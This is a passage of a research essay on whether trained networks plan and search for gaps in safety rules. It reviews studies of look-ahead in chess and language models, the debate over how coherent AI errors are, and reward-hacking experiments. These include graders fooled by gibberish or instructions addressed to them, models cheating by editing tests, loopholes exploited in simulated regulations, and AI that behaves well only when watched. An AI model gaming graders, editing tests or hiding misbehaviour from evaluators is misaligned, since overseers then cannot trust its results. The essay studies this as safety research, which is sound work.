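The network's choice between the two goals is partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the goals required different turns, a simple statistical model using three distances predicted the choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. A planner that counted steps would ignore straight-line distance. The network seems more likely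 to go to the cheese when the straight-line distance is short, which is the kind of context-dependent influence that shard theory predicts.

Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 groups of activations track the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these with activations from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, and the network's preferred move at the decisive junction changed in 40% of cases. When the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the preferred move changed in only 11%. They could often redirect the network by raising one of 32,768 activations, but they struggled to send it far from its usual path to the corner. Moving the cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

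These experiments found internal goal signals that affect behaviour, but they didn't test whether the network compares routes. A network can head toward a signal without predicting what will happen along the way.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best evidence for planning inside a network comes from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a neural network with a separate search program that explores possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. On its own, the network picks a move in a single pass.

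They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning first move. They discarded those that Leela got wrong and those that a weaker network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve the latter. That left about 22,500. They then looked for traces of the third move in the winning line, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. In one of the later layers, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding two that were bound to matter, had an average effect of only 0.55. A probe could identify the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy,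 compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

They also found a component that often carries information from that square back to the square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. The network was therefore using a future move to choose its current one.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, though. They didn't test whether Leela compares several, and the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument depends on that comparison. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, a 2025 follow-up, found evidence that the network can consider several branches. It also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead and the results vary a lot between types of puzzle.

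### Solutions that the network finds and drops

A network can find a good plan and still not act on it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 hard puzzles where stopping at an intermediate layer would produce the winning move, but the full network produced a different one.

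Look-ahead worked in these puzzles much as it does in the ones Leela solves. The network's second output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the correct move above the position after the network's chosen move in 97% of the puzzles. Most of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. The last layers seem to apply a learned preference for safe play, which in chess means protecting the king and avoiding threats. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

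The causal tests cover one network, and the researchers don't know exactly how it implements the preference. But the result suggests that habit could stop a policy from using a gap that its look-ahead has found. A policy driving a van might calculate that the staff lane is fastest and still take the main road because it nearly always does.

That protection might not last. When Sandmann and colleagues restored Leela's search program, the full engine recovered the dropped solutions, given enough search. They also calculated what Leela's training procedure would have taught the network in these positions, and it put 93.1% of the weight on the correct move. Training on such positions would therefore have worked against the cautious habit. If only the van's caution keeps it out of a high-scoring lane, an outer search or more training could lead it into that lane.

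### Boxes and rhymes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player can push boxes onto targets but not pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used probes to predict many features from a network's activations. Most of the probes were accurate, but editing the activations they read usually had little effect on behaviour. Only edits based on the probe for the directions in which boxes would move had a strong effect, and when two plans were equally good, the researchers could use this probe to make the network follow one of them. Sandmann and colleagues cite two newer Sokoban studies, from 2025 and 2026, that also found planning circuits with a causal role.

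The standard test for planning in language models uses rhyme. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model could choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line, or it could choose the rhyme first and write the line to lead to it.

In an early experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the output changed.

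Work on smaller open models has since given mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of this kind of planning in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) steered the intended rhyme and checked whether the words before it also changed, as they should if the model is choosing them to lead to that rhyme. Those words changed more than random variation would explain in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

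Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, are more sceptical. They tested three model families at more than ten sizes and could read the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line, more clearly in larger models. But patching those activations showed that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them. The other models relied on the first line's rhyme word throughout, so they didn't need a stored plan at the line break.

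The different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Steering shows what a model does when researchers strengthen a signal, while patching shows which signals the model relies on during normal operation. A model might follow a plan that researchers insert into its activations even if it doesn't normally form one there.

A language model can also plan in plain text. Current systems often write out their reasoning before they act. If a model lists several ways around an obstacle and picks one, the policy is searching, whether or not its activations show that it plans rhymes in advance.

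### Skill from many narrow rules

Some abilities that seem to come from a general method come from a large collection of shortcuts. Sandmann and colleagues cite Nikankin and others (2025), who found that networks can do arithmetic by combining many heuristics. One heuristic might favour answers in a certain range, and another those with a certain last digit. If enough of them overlap, the correct answer gets the most support, even though no part of the network carries out the addition as a person would on paper.

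Leela's chess skill seems to mix look-ahead with rules of thumb. In one puzzle, its early layers ranked queen moves highest at first, then captures, then checks. Later, a quiet rook move ranked highest, and the winning knight sacrifice took first place only at the end. Jenner and colleagues chose positions where rules of thumb were likely to fail, and they didn't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

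A policy can plan in some situations and use heuristics in others, so finding one planning circuit or many heuristics doesn't show how it works in every situation. A van's network might use heuristics on familiar streets and look ahead when it reaches a barrier. It might do the opposite if it had practised difficult routes far more than blocked ones.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

The statistical evidence comes from a debate about whether more intelligent systems pursue their goals more consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that fears about an AI pursuing the wrong goal usually assume that a superintelligent AI would be "supercoherent". He described people, who are intelligent but often inconsistent, as a "hot mess". Respondents to his survey judged more intelligent animals, machines and organizations to be less coherent.

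Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much individual attempts differ from that average. The paper defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if nearly all of the error comes from differences between attempts.

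The delivery van shows what this number leaves out. Suppose the main road is the correct choice, but the van takes the staff lane on a fraction p of its trips. If we code each route as 1 when the van takes it and 0 otherwise, and measure squared error, then

bias² = 2p²

variance = 2p(1 − p)

error-incoherence = 1 − p

A van that always takes the lane has an error-incoherence of 0. One that takes the lane on 1% of trips has an error-incoherence of 0.99, even though all its errors involve the same gap. Rare mistakes count mostly as variance, so a high value doesn't mean that the mistakes have nothing in common.

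### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. For multiple-choice questions they mainly used a version of the split based on KL divergence, but squared error gave similar results.

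In every setting, error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was more incoherent than the shorter half, although about equally accurate. This controls for difficulty but doesn't prove that length causes the inconsistency, because some questions may allow a long argument for several answers but a short argument for only one.

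But when the researchers asked for longer reasoning by raising a model's reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also lowered it, because variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same.

The effect of model size depended on the task. Among Qwen3 models answering general-knowledge questions, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimizer moving step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they improved more at identifying the target than at reaching it reliably.

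Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### What the results don't cover

The paper notes that it doesn't identify the mechanism behind the trends. It also notes that its method only works with a known correct answer, so it provides little evidence about hidden or open-ended goals.

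The most important limit for the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument concerns where bias comes from. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the difference between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the difference between that objective and what the designers intended. They believe their tasks involved little of the second kind, because answer keys and tests describe what people want fairly well.

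A gap in a safety rule belongs to the second kind, so a van that learns its objective perfectly will take the staff lane every time. Hägele and colleagues worry that when the objective is poor, this kind of error will make up most of the total as models improve, because the other parts shrink. They therefore think reward hacking deserves relatively more attention. Their results are some evidence that policies don't consistently pursue goals they weren't trained on, but not evidence that training doesn't find gaps.

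### Do larger models contradict themselves more?

The claim about model size drew the most criticism. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that in most of the experiments on size, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. It also objects to the measure, because a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever failed.

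One of the paper's authors replied that such a model would still be safer than one with the figures reversed, because its rare failures wouldn't serve a consistent goal. He agreed that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, and the team revised it to make clear that the measure concerns only errors. A commenter pointed out that random behaviour can be the best strategy, as it is in rock-paper-scissors against a strong opponent. The measure would treat that variation as noise.

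The two sides also disagreed about deceptive AI. The author said it would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. The critic replied that it could look friendly and incoherent while people were measuring it. Both can be true, since the author was describing what the AI eventually does and the critic was describing what it does in a test. For example, a van that stays out of the lane until nobody is checking will show no consistent bias toward the lane in a test it recognizes.

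Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that a model's answers can vary for harmless reasons, such as an ambiguous question or no preference between the options. They wrote 175 short questions where neither is likely, and asked each model every question 20 times. Another language model grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that most conventional measures of consistency improve with model size.

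These findings are compatible with the original paper's. As a model grows, it may make fewer errors and contradict itself less often, while its remaining errors become more scattered. Graham and colleagues also don't claim to have shown that leading models are coherent, because they designed their test to catch only glaring contradictions.

They did find glaring contradictions in models that researchers had trained on narrow bad behaviour. One model, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked 20 times who it was. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for a misaligned AI, but a model this inconsistent may not show how a system with a stable bad goal would behave.

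### Agents that repeat the same mistake

Language-model agents make consistent errors on some tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) identified 61 combinations of a model and a hard task in which the model behaved much the same way on every run. The scoring marked 52 of them wrong, and the paper classifies about 70% of those as genuine cases of a model committing to a wrong answer. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested four models on 50 coding tasks each. GPT-5 was consistent but wrong on 19 tasks and Llama 4 on 33. On seven tasks, at least three of the four models were consistent but wrong.

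Other failures are inconsistent. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) studied 11 model families and found that agents often fail because they drift from an approach that usually works. Their behaviour varied most on tasks they solved only some of the time, and less on tasks they always failed.

When several models make the same wrong repair, the most likely explanation is that the task description led them to the same misreading. As with Arbital's chess program and its queen, we don't need to assume that each model searched for a flaw in the tests.

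Scattered failures can also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, suggests that a model may lose track of an instruction during a long task, fail to check for a danger it could have found, or weigh its values wrongly. It proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision, but reports no results. If a reminder keeps the van off the school street, the van had probably lost track of the rule rather than worked around it.

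### One attempt in a hundred

Scattered errors may sound safer than consistent ones, but a system that rarely finds a gap will probably find it if it tries often enough. If each attempt finds the gap with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of finding it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.01 of using the gap, the chance of at least one use is about 10% over 10 attempts, 63% over 100 and 95% over 300. Avoiding the gap in 99 of 100 attempts is therefore little reassurance if one use does irreversible damage.

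The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent. They might not be if the 1% is an average over many tasks, where the agent always finds a gap on one task in a hundred and never on the others. If the agent then repeats a single randomly chosen task, its chance of finding a gap stays at 1% however often it tries. Trying 100 different tasks chosen at random still gives it a 63% chance of finding at least one.

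A developer may also select among the attempts. Say the van's network takes the staff lane on 1% of trips and the main road on the rest. The developer uses best-of-100 sampling many times, keeping the highest-scoring trip from each batch of 100. The staff lane scores higher, so a trip that uses it is kept whenever the batch contains one. If the developer then trains a new network to imitate the kept trips and repeats the process once, these percentages change as follows.

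| Network | Trips by the staff lane | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 0.99 |
| After one round of selection | 63% | 0.37 |
| After two rounds | nearly 100% | nearly 0 |

The original network's errors look scattered, while the last network seems to use the lane deliberately. None of the networks has to plan for this to happen. Selection turned variance into bias because one of the scattered errors scored higher than the others.

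The outcome depends on how the developer combines the attempts. A majority vote over the original network's 100 trips would almost certainly choose the main road, and so would a grader that subtracted harm from the score. This is why averaging helped in Hägele and colleagues' experiments, but keeping the highest-scoring attempt can make things worse.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks, with three tries at each, and made their tools fail at random. As the failure rate rose from 0 to 60%, the share of tasks that agents solved at least once stayed nearly flat, but the share they solved all three times fell sharply. For Claude Opus 4.6, the difference between the two shares grew from 9.9% to 20.5%. Someone who saw only the best of the three tries would hardly notice that the agents had become less consistent. A few tries can also hide an agent's use of gaps in its safety rules, because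 the unwanted attempt that uses a gap is the rare one.

### From chess to safety rules

Leela's network already works with a kind of filter. It scores every possible move, and a separate step removes the illegal ones and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If someone also removed the highest-scoring legal move, another would automatically take first place, which alone wouldn't make the network a gap-seeker. A stronger sign would be if the replacement were good for the same reason as the removed move, and the evidence of look-ahead over several branches suggests that it sometimes would be.

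But Leela can plan only over what it represents. It receives the pieces on a board and chooses among chess moves, so it can't plan to distract its opponent, however well it plays. To plan around a safety rule, a policy must predict what the rule will block and where the permitted alternatives lead. It must also act on those predictions, and Leela's dropped solutions show that a network can fail to do so even when its look-ahead succeeds.

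Language models differ from other trained networks because their training text includes a great deal about rules, inspections and loopholes. A model may have no useful information about the filter on its outputs even if it can plan a rhyme, but if it can explain how people evade a tax, it has much of the knowledge it would need to evade a rule of its own. Testing whether it uses that knowledge requires giving it a task in which a rule blocks one way to reach the goal.

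## When one loophole is closed, which does training find next?

Training can make using a gap routine even if the network never compares its options, as it did with the delivery van and the staff lane. That example had only one gap. If there are several, it matters which one training amplifies first and which one the policy uses next when designers close the first.

### How grading in groups reinforces a loophole

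Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a grader gives each one a reward. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the answer's advantage, replaces the raw reward in the policy-gradient update. If the grader accepts one answer out of eight, that answer has an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts seven, each of them has an advantage of only 0.35. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the update.

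Training can reinforce a loophole only if the model sometimes produces it and the grader accepts it. Reinforcing one answer also tends to make similar ones more likely, so training can lead to behaviours the model didn't show at the start, but only through behaviours it did show.

### Predicting the first loophole

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether this simple account is enough to predict which loophole training will exploit first. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The only reward came from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference solution. Such graders wrongly accept some answers that contain no mathematics. The study covers 14 types of these answers, including bare punctuation, gibberish, instructions addressed to the grader and empty claims that the answer is correct.

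For each type, Lyu and colleagues measured two things before training began. Propensity is how often the starting model produces answers of that type, and the false-acceptance rate is how often the grader marks them as correct. Multiplying the two gives the exposure:

exposure = propensity × false-acceptance rate

Each training step used 256 responses, so the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step is 256 times the exposure. In one run, 2.13% of responses claimed special expertise instead of giving an answer, and the grader accepted 61% of these claims, which makes about 3.3 rewarded responses per step. Only 0.59% of responses asserted that the answer could be proved, so even though the grader accepted 90% of these assertions, they made only about 1.4 rewarded responses per step. Training amplified the claims of expertise, although a gap-seeking optimizer with information about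 the grader would have chosen the assertions of provability.

These behaviours were too rare to study in the original model, since only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers belonged to any of the 14 types. To make them more common, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with examples of the loopholes. Each type made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the training examples. The researchers rotated these percentages among the types across three versions of the model, so that the types a grader accepted most often were not always the ones the model produced most often.

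The researchers did 36 main runs, 33 seeded and three unseeded, using seven graders. They counted a loophole as exploited once wrongly accepted answers of that type had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive checks. This happened in 12 of the main runs. Ten further runs tested predictions recorded in advance. In four, the researchers blocked one loophole, and in the other six they seeded only two types, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The table shows the number of runs in which each measure identified the loophole that training exploited first.

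| Measure | Main runs with exploitation (12) | One loophole blocked (4) | Two loopholes seeded (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| False-acceptance rate alone | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The researchers chose the last ten runs so that exposure would disagree with at least one of the other measures, which makes those other measures look worse than they would on a random selection of runs. They did not choose the 12 main runs this way, and in five of those, the first loophole exploited had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-acceptance rate.

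Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-acceptance rate in predicting which loopholes training exploits at all. Given one exploited and one unexploited loophole from the 24 runs with the four main graders, exposure ranks the exploited one higher about 97% of the time, compared with about 94% for the false-acceptance rate. A developer who knows only the grader's weaknesses can therefore predict fairly well which loopholes training will exploit, but would be poor at predicting which it will exploit first.

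Doubling exposure to a loophole also cut the number of steps before exploitation began by about half, as we would expect if it takes a roughly fixed number of rewards to establish a loophole. In the main runs, the policy had received between 234 and 804 rewards from each exploited loophole by the time exploitation began.

A grader's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether training would exploit it. One grader judged 97.9% of the model's ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. On hard problems, training exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate grader more readily accepted a few kinds of nonsense that the policy could produce.

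All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model solved on only one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, loopholes with much higher exposure stayed rare. Early in training, the graders accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. Compared with easy problems, an accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems, where it was often the only success in its group. The incentive to exploit a loophole can thus rise without any change to the loophole.

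The formula for exposure uses only what the starting model produces and what the grader accepts to predict the order in which training exploits loopholes. The policy doesn't have to search for them, and the prediction holds whether or not the policy understood something about the grader, which it might have.

The study also covers only one small model, trained for 300 steps on one kind of problem, and the seeded main runs started from only three versions of that model. The researchers supplied the loopholes, and none of the three unseeded runs led to exploitation. The experiments are good evidence about which of several available loopholes training amplifies, but not about how loopholes become available in ordinary training.

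### Blocking one loophole

The four runs with a blocked loophole are the most direct test of how a patch changes what training finds. They repeated earlier runs with the same starting policy and grader, but added a rule that rejected every answer of one type.

In two runs, blocking the loophole that the grader accepted most often did not change which loophole training exploited first, because training had been amplifying a different one all along. A designer who patches the grader's worst weakness may therefore not affect what training exploits first.

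In the other two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the loophole that training had exploited first. Training began to exploit another loophole only 10 and 20 steps later than it had begun to exploit the original. In one run, this was the loophole with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. In the other, it was the one ranked third. The predicted loophole had a false-acceptance rate of 30%, but the grader was accepting 26% of all the model's answers, so exploiting it brought almost no advantage over giving an ordinary answer. Lyu and colleagues also tried a refined score that takes the average acceptance rate into account. It ranked the loophole exploited in this run second, and correctly predicted the one exploited in each of the other three.

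When a rule closed the first loophole, training quickly moved to another. The experiment didn't measure whether the new loophole resembled the old one. The replacement was "nearest" in the sense that the policy already produced it fairly often and the grader rewarded it. To predict where training will go next, designers would do better to sample the policy and test the grader than to look for variations on the last exploit they saw.

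The rule also applied from the first step, whereas in practice designers often patch a loophole after a policy has learned to use it.

### Why a second loophole can take over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first loophole training finds but not necessarily the last. In six of the runs, a second loophole became established after the first, and in all six the grader accepted the second more often. In three of the runs with two seeded loopholes, the second had replaced the first by step 300, even though its initial exposure was lower than that of any loophole exploited in the main runs.

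GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. Early in training, most answers in the group are ordinary ones that the grader often rejects, so almost any loophole scores above average. Once the whole group uses the first loophole, the average rises to that loophole's acceptance rate, and only a strategy that the grader accepts more often can still become more common.

A simplified model shows the whole sequence. Suppose the van's deadline is so tight that a grader accepts only 20% of its ordinary trips. The grader accepts 70% of trips through the staff lane and 90% of trips through the car park next door. At first the van uses the lane on 2.5% of trips and the car park on 0.5%. The share of each kind of trip then grows at a rate equal to its acceptance rate minus the average acceptance rate, in arbitrary units of time.

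| Time | Ordinary trips | Staff lane | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 67% | 21% | 11% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 54% |
| 20 | nearly 0% | 8% | 92% |

The staff lane leads at first because its exposure is almost four times the car park's. The car park overtakes it later because the grader accepts the car park more often. The policy never compares the gaps, but by the end it behaves like an agent that has found the best one.

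In the model, a late patch may also do little because training has been reinforcing both gaps, the staff lane and the car park, although the designers would probably have noticed only the more common one. By time 5, the van uses the car park on 11% of its trips, up from 0.5% at the start. If the designers ban the staff lane then, car-park trips need another 2.5 units of time to outnumber ordinary trips, instead of the 7.5 they would have needed from the start.

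In real training, a loophole that the grader accepts more often can replace another only if the model keeps using it long enough for training to reinforce it. In one run by Lyu and colleagues, such a loophole disappeared from the model's answers before it could gain, and the first loophole stayed in place. Training may also never reinforce a loophole that the policy hardly ever uses. If the policy produces some behaviour once in 100,000 answers, a run of 300 steps with 256 answers each has only about a 54% chance of producing it at all, and one reward would rarely be enough to establish it.

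### A patch after every exploit

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup closer to Arbital's story, in which the programmers respond to every exploit with a new rule. Its benchmark, SocioHack, consists of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations, on subjects such as securities trading, drug patents and airline tickets, as they stood before certain known loopholes were closed. Twenty are invented institutions with planted loopholes, and the last twenty move those institutions to fictional worlds.

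The model being trained reads the rules, the scoring criteria and all the patches so far, then writes a plan in prose. Its instructions are to get a high score, with no mention of loopholes. A second language model translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out the consequences from a fixed description of the environment, and calculates the score. Plans that violate a patch get no reward. After each round, the system turns every successful exploit into a new patch. A normal run has ten rounds of six plans each.

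The researchers then compared the exploits with the historical fixes, which the model had never been shown. Recall is the percentage of those fixes for which the model found a matching exploit. They also tried three methods that used the same number of plans but left the model's weights unchanged. One sampled all the plans at once, without patches. Another prompted the model repeatedly and showed it the growing list of patches. The third was an evolutionary search that combined and altered the best plans so far.

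| Method | Real rules | Invented institutions | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Sampling all at once | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search | 53% | 52% | 59% |

On the real rules, training did best, but the frozen model found matches for 54% of the historical fixes in a single pass. The starting policy could therefore already reach most of the gaps, as the work on exposure would suggest. Repeated prompting did worst on these rules, even though that model also saw its patches. Liu and colleagues conclude that patches alone don't lead a model to new loopholes, and that the changes to its weights keep it moving on to new ones.

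Recall measures the share of historical fixes that the discovered exploits matched, not how often a policy moved to a new gap. The first exploit found in each training run matched 44% of the fixes on average, and all the later ones together raised this to 61%. One plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of the ten fixes for its environment because it combined several tricks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated matching may give too much credit to broad plans. Finding new exploits after each patch therefore accounts for less of the result than the overall figure suggests.

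### Penalties, anchoring and longer runs

To discourage exploitation, Liu and colleagues also multiplied the penalties in the scoring criteria, such as the points lost for a suspended account, by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on recall. This result is expected from the general form of the argument, because the penalty for any option the criteria fail to cover is zero, whatever the multiplier.

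A KL penalty did not help much either. In three environments, average recall was 0.70 without the penalty and between 0.67 and 0.73 at five strengths. A single loophole in one environment can cause a difference that small. The starting model was a poor anchor, since it could find more than half of the loopholes by itself. The runs were also short, so the policy may not have moved far enough for the penalty to matter.

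Making the model's sampling less varied was the strongest defence, lowering average recall to 0.57, while more varied sampling raised it to 0.80. This supports the idea that training depends on what the policy tries, although a policy that tries fewer things will also find fewer good solutions.

In five of the real rule systems, training continued for 100 rounds. Loopholes accumulated throughout, and the final totals ranged from 12 for the salary cap in professional basketball to 65 for airline tickets. In the environments for drug patents and credit cards, later plans kept the mechanism of an earlier exploit while adapting to the wording of the patches. Many patches had banned a visible way of scoring points but left the underlying mechanism alone.

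This is the best evidence in either study for the stronger claim that the next gap will resemble the last. But the patches were often narrow, and the result might have been different if a competent regulator had written them.

The patches reduced what the model could gain. For airline tickets, the highest score came in the first round, before any patches, and in four of the five environments scores peaked early and then declined. In the last round, no plan passed the checks in four environments, and 17% did in the other. A rising count of loopholes therefore doesn't mean the patches achieved nothing. When an optimizer loses its best option and moves to the next-best, successive gaps are also worth less, unless new and better options appear.

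### How much of the search did the experiment build in?

The reward in SocioHack favours novelty more than most training does. A valid plan earns between 1 and 2 if it beats the best score so far and between 0.5 and 1.5 if it doesn't, depending on its rank within the group. Under an ordinary reward, a policy can keep using one exploit and earn the same amount each time. Patches would make an old exploit worthless in any training setup, but SocioHack also gives a bonus for beating the best earlier score. Some of the persistent movement from gap to gap therefore comes from SocioHack's design.

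The simulator is also a language model, so training may have exploited its mistakes instead of the rules. Liu and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Human annotators judged the simulator's translation of plans into actions to be reasonable 89.8% of the time. In another test, the model guessed which of two plans the simulator had scored higher and was right only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers take this as evidence that training exploited the rules and not the simulator's preferences.

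That inference is weaker than it looks, because training can adapt a policy to a grader that the policy doesn't understand. The models that Lyu and colleagues trained didn't need to know why a grader accepted gibberish. The result is better evidence about the policy itself, since a model that can't tell which plan will score higher probably isn't choosing its plans by accurately predicting their scores. When the researchers asked the model to review its own successful exploits, it recognized only 37% of them as exploitative. Both findings suggest that much of the selection happened in training, although the model could see the rules and patches when it wrote its plans and may have done some searching of its own.

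Training's lack of a clear lead on the invented rules is harder to interpret. It roughly tied with evolutionary search on the invented institutions and did worse than sampling from the frozen model in the fictional worlds. Liu and colleagues explain that each invented environment is built around a planted loophole, so there is little left to find after that one. Real regulations, by contrast, have many interacting weaknesses.

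Another possibility is that training helped the model use what it had read about real regulations, whose loopholes are publicly documented. Memory can't be the only explanation, because the frozen model did well in the fictional worlds. The best version trained only on the real rules also beat direct training on both invented sets by more than 15 percentage points, which is some evidence that training teaches a general skill. But the researchers picked that version from several checkpoints, so the size of the difference may be partly luck. I would not treat the 61% figure as a measure of how well training finds loopholes that are new to a model.

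### Near to the policy first, then toward the score

Lyu and colleagues describe a search that starts with the policy's existing habits, and Liu and colleagues describe one that continues as the rules change. The two accounts are compatible if "nearest" means close to what the policy already does. Training first reinforces a gap that the policy uses often enough to collect rewards. As training continues, it increasingly favors the higher-scoring gaps among those the policy still tries.

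How far a policy gets along this path depends on how long the developers train it and how varied its behaviour remains. A short run may end with a mediocre gap that happened to be common, while a longer one may end with the best gap within reach. The policy may also miss a high-scoring gap because it never tries it during training. The optimizer in Arbital's story, by contrast, only needs to represent an option to choose it.

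Similarity between successive exploits is then a side effect. It will be high when a policy's habits are closely related, or when a patch blocks only one of the many forms of an exploit that the policy can produce. In the runs with a blocked loophole, the rule rejected an entire type of answer, and training moved to a different type.

### What decides when hacking begins?

The three unseeded runs by Lyu and colleagues raise the question of how a policy comes to use a loophole often enough for training to amplify it. One source of this behavior is the data that developers use to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic task in which a model can cheat by changing either the problem or the test that checks its solution. When they trained eight models directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

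They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a correct answer. They kept every solution that passed the test, a common way to filter such data, so about 1.2% of the examples were cheats. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but several learned to within 100 steps, and two eventually cheated on more than 96% of problems. One model of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, never learned to cheat.

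In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. All three models they tested started cheating earlier when the proportion of cheats was higher. In one model, the proportion affected only how quickly it reached its final cheating rate, which was about 80% in every case. In the other two, the lowest proportion also led to a lower final rate.

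The fine-tuning also seems to affect which loophole a model uses. A model that had seen the cheating examples attacked the test almost every time, whereas a model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone always changed the problem. The two models differed in size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the examples, but it fits the idea that training amplifies the gap closest to the policy's existing behaviour, even when another gap would earn the same reward.

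Lyu and colleagues cite CATCH, a 2026 study of coding tasks with built-in loopholes, which found that the timing of reward hacking depends on how prone a model is to it at the start and how hard it is to earn the reward honestly.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that a model's initial rate of hacking is not enough to predict onset, defined as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. In 325 training runs on programming problems with two kinds of loophole, some models that hacked more often at the start reached onset later than models that hacked less. The same starting model could also reach it at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem.

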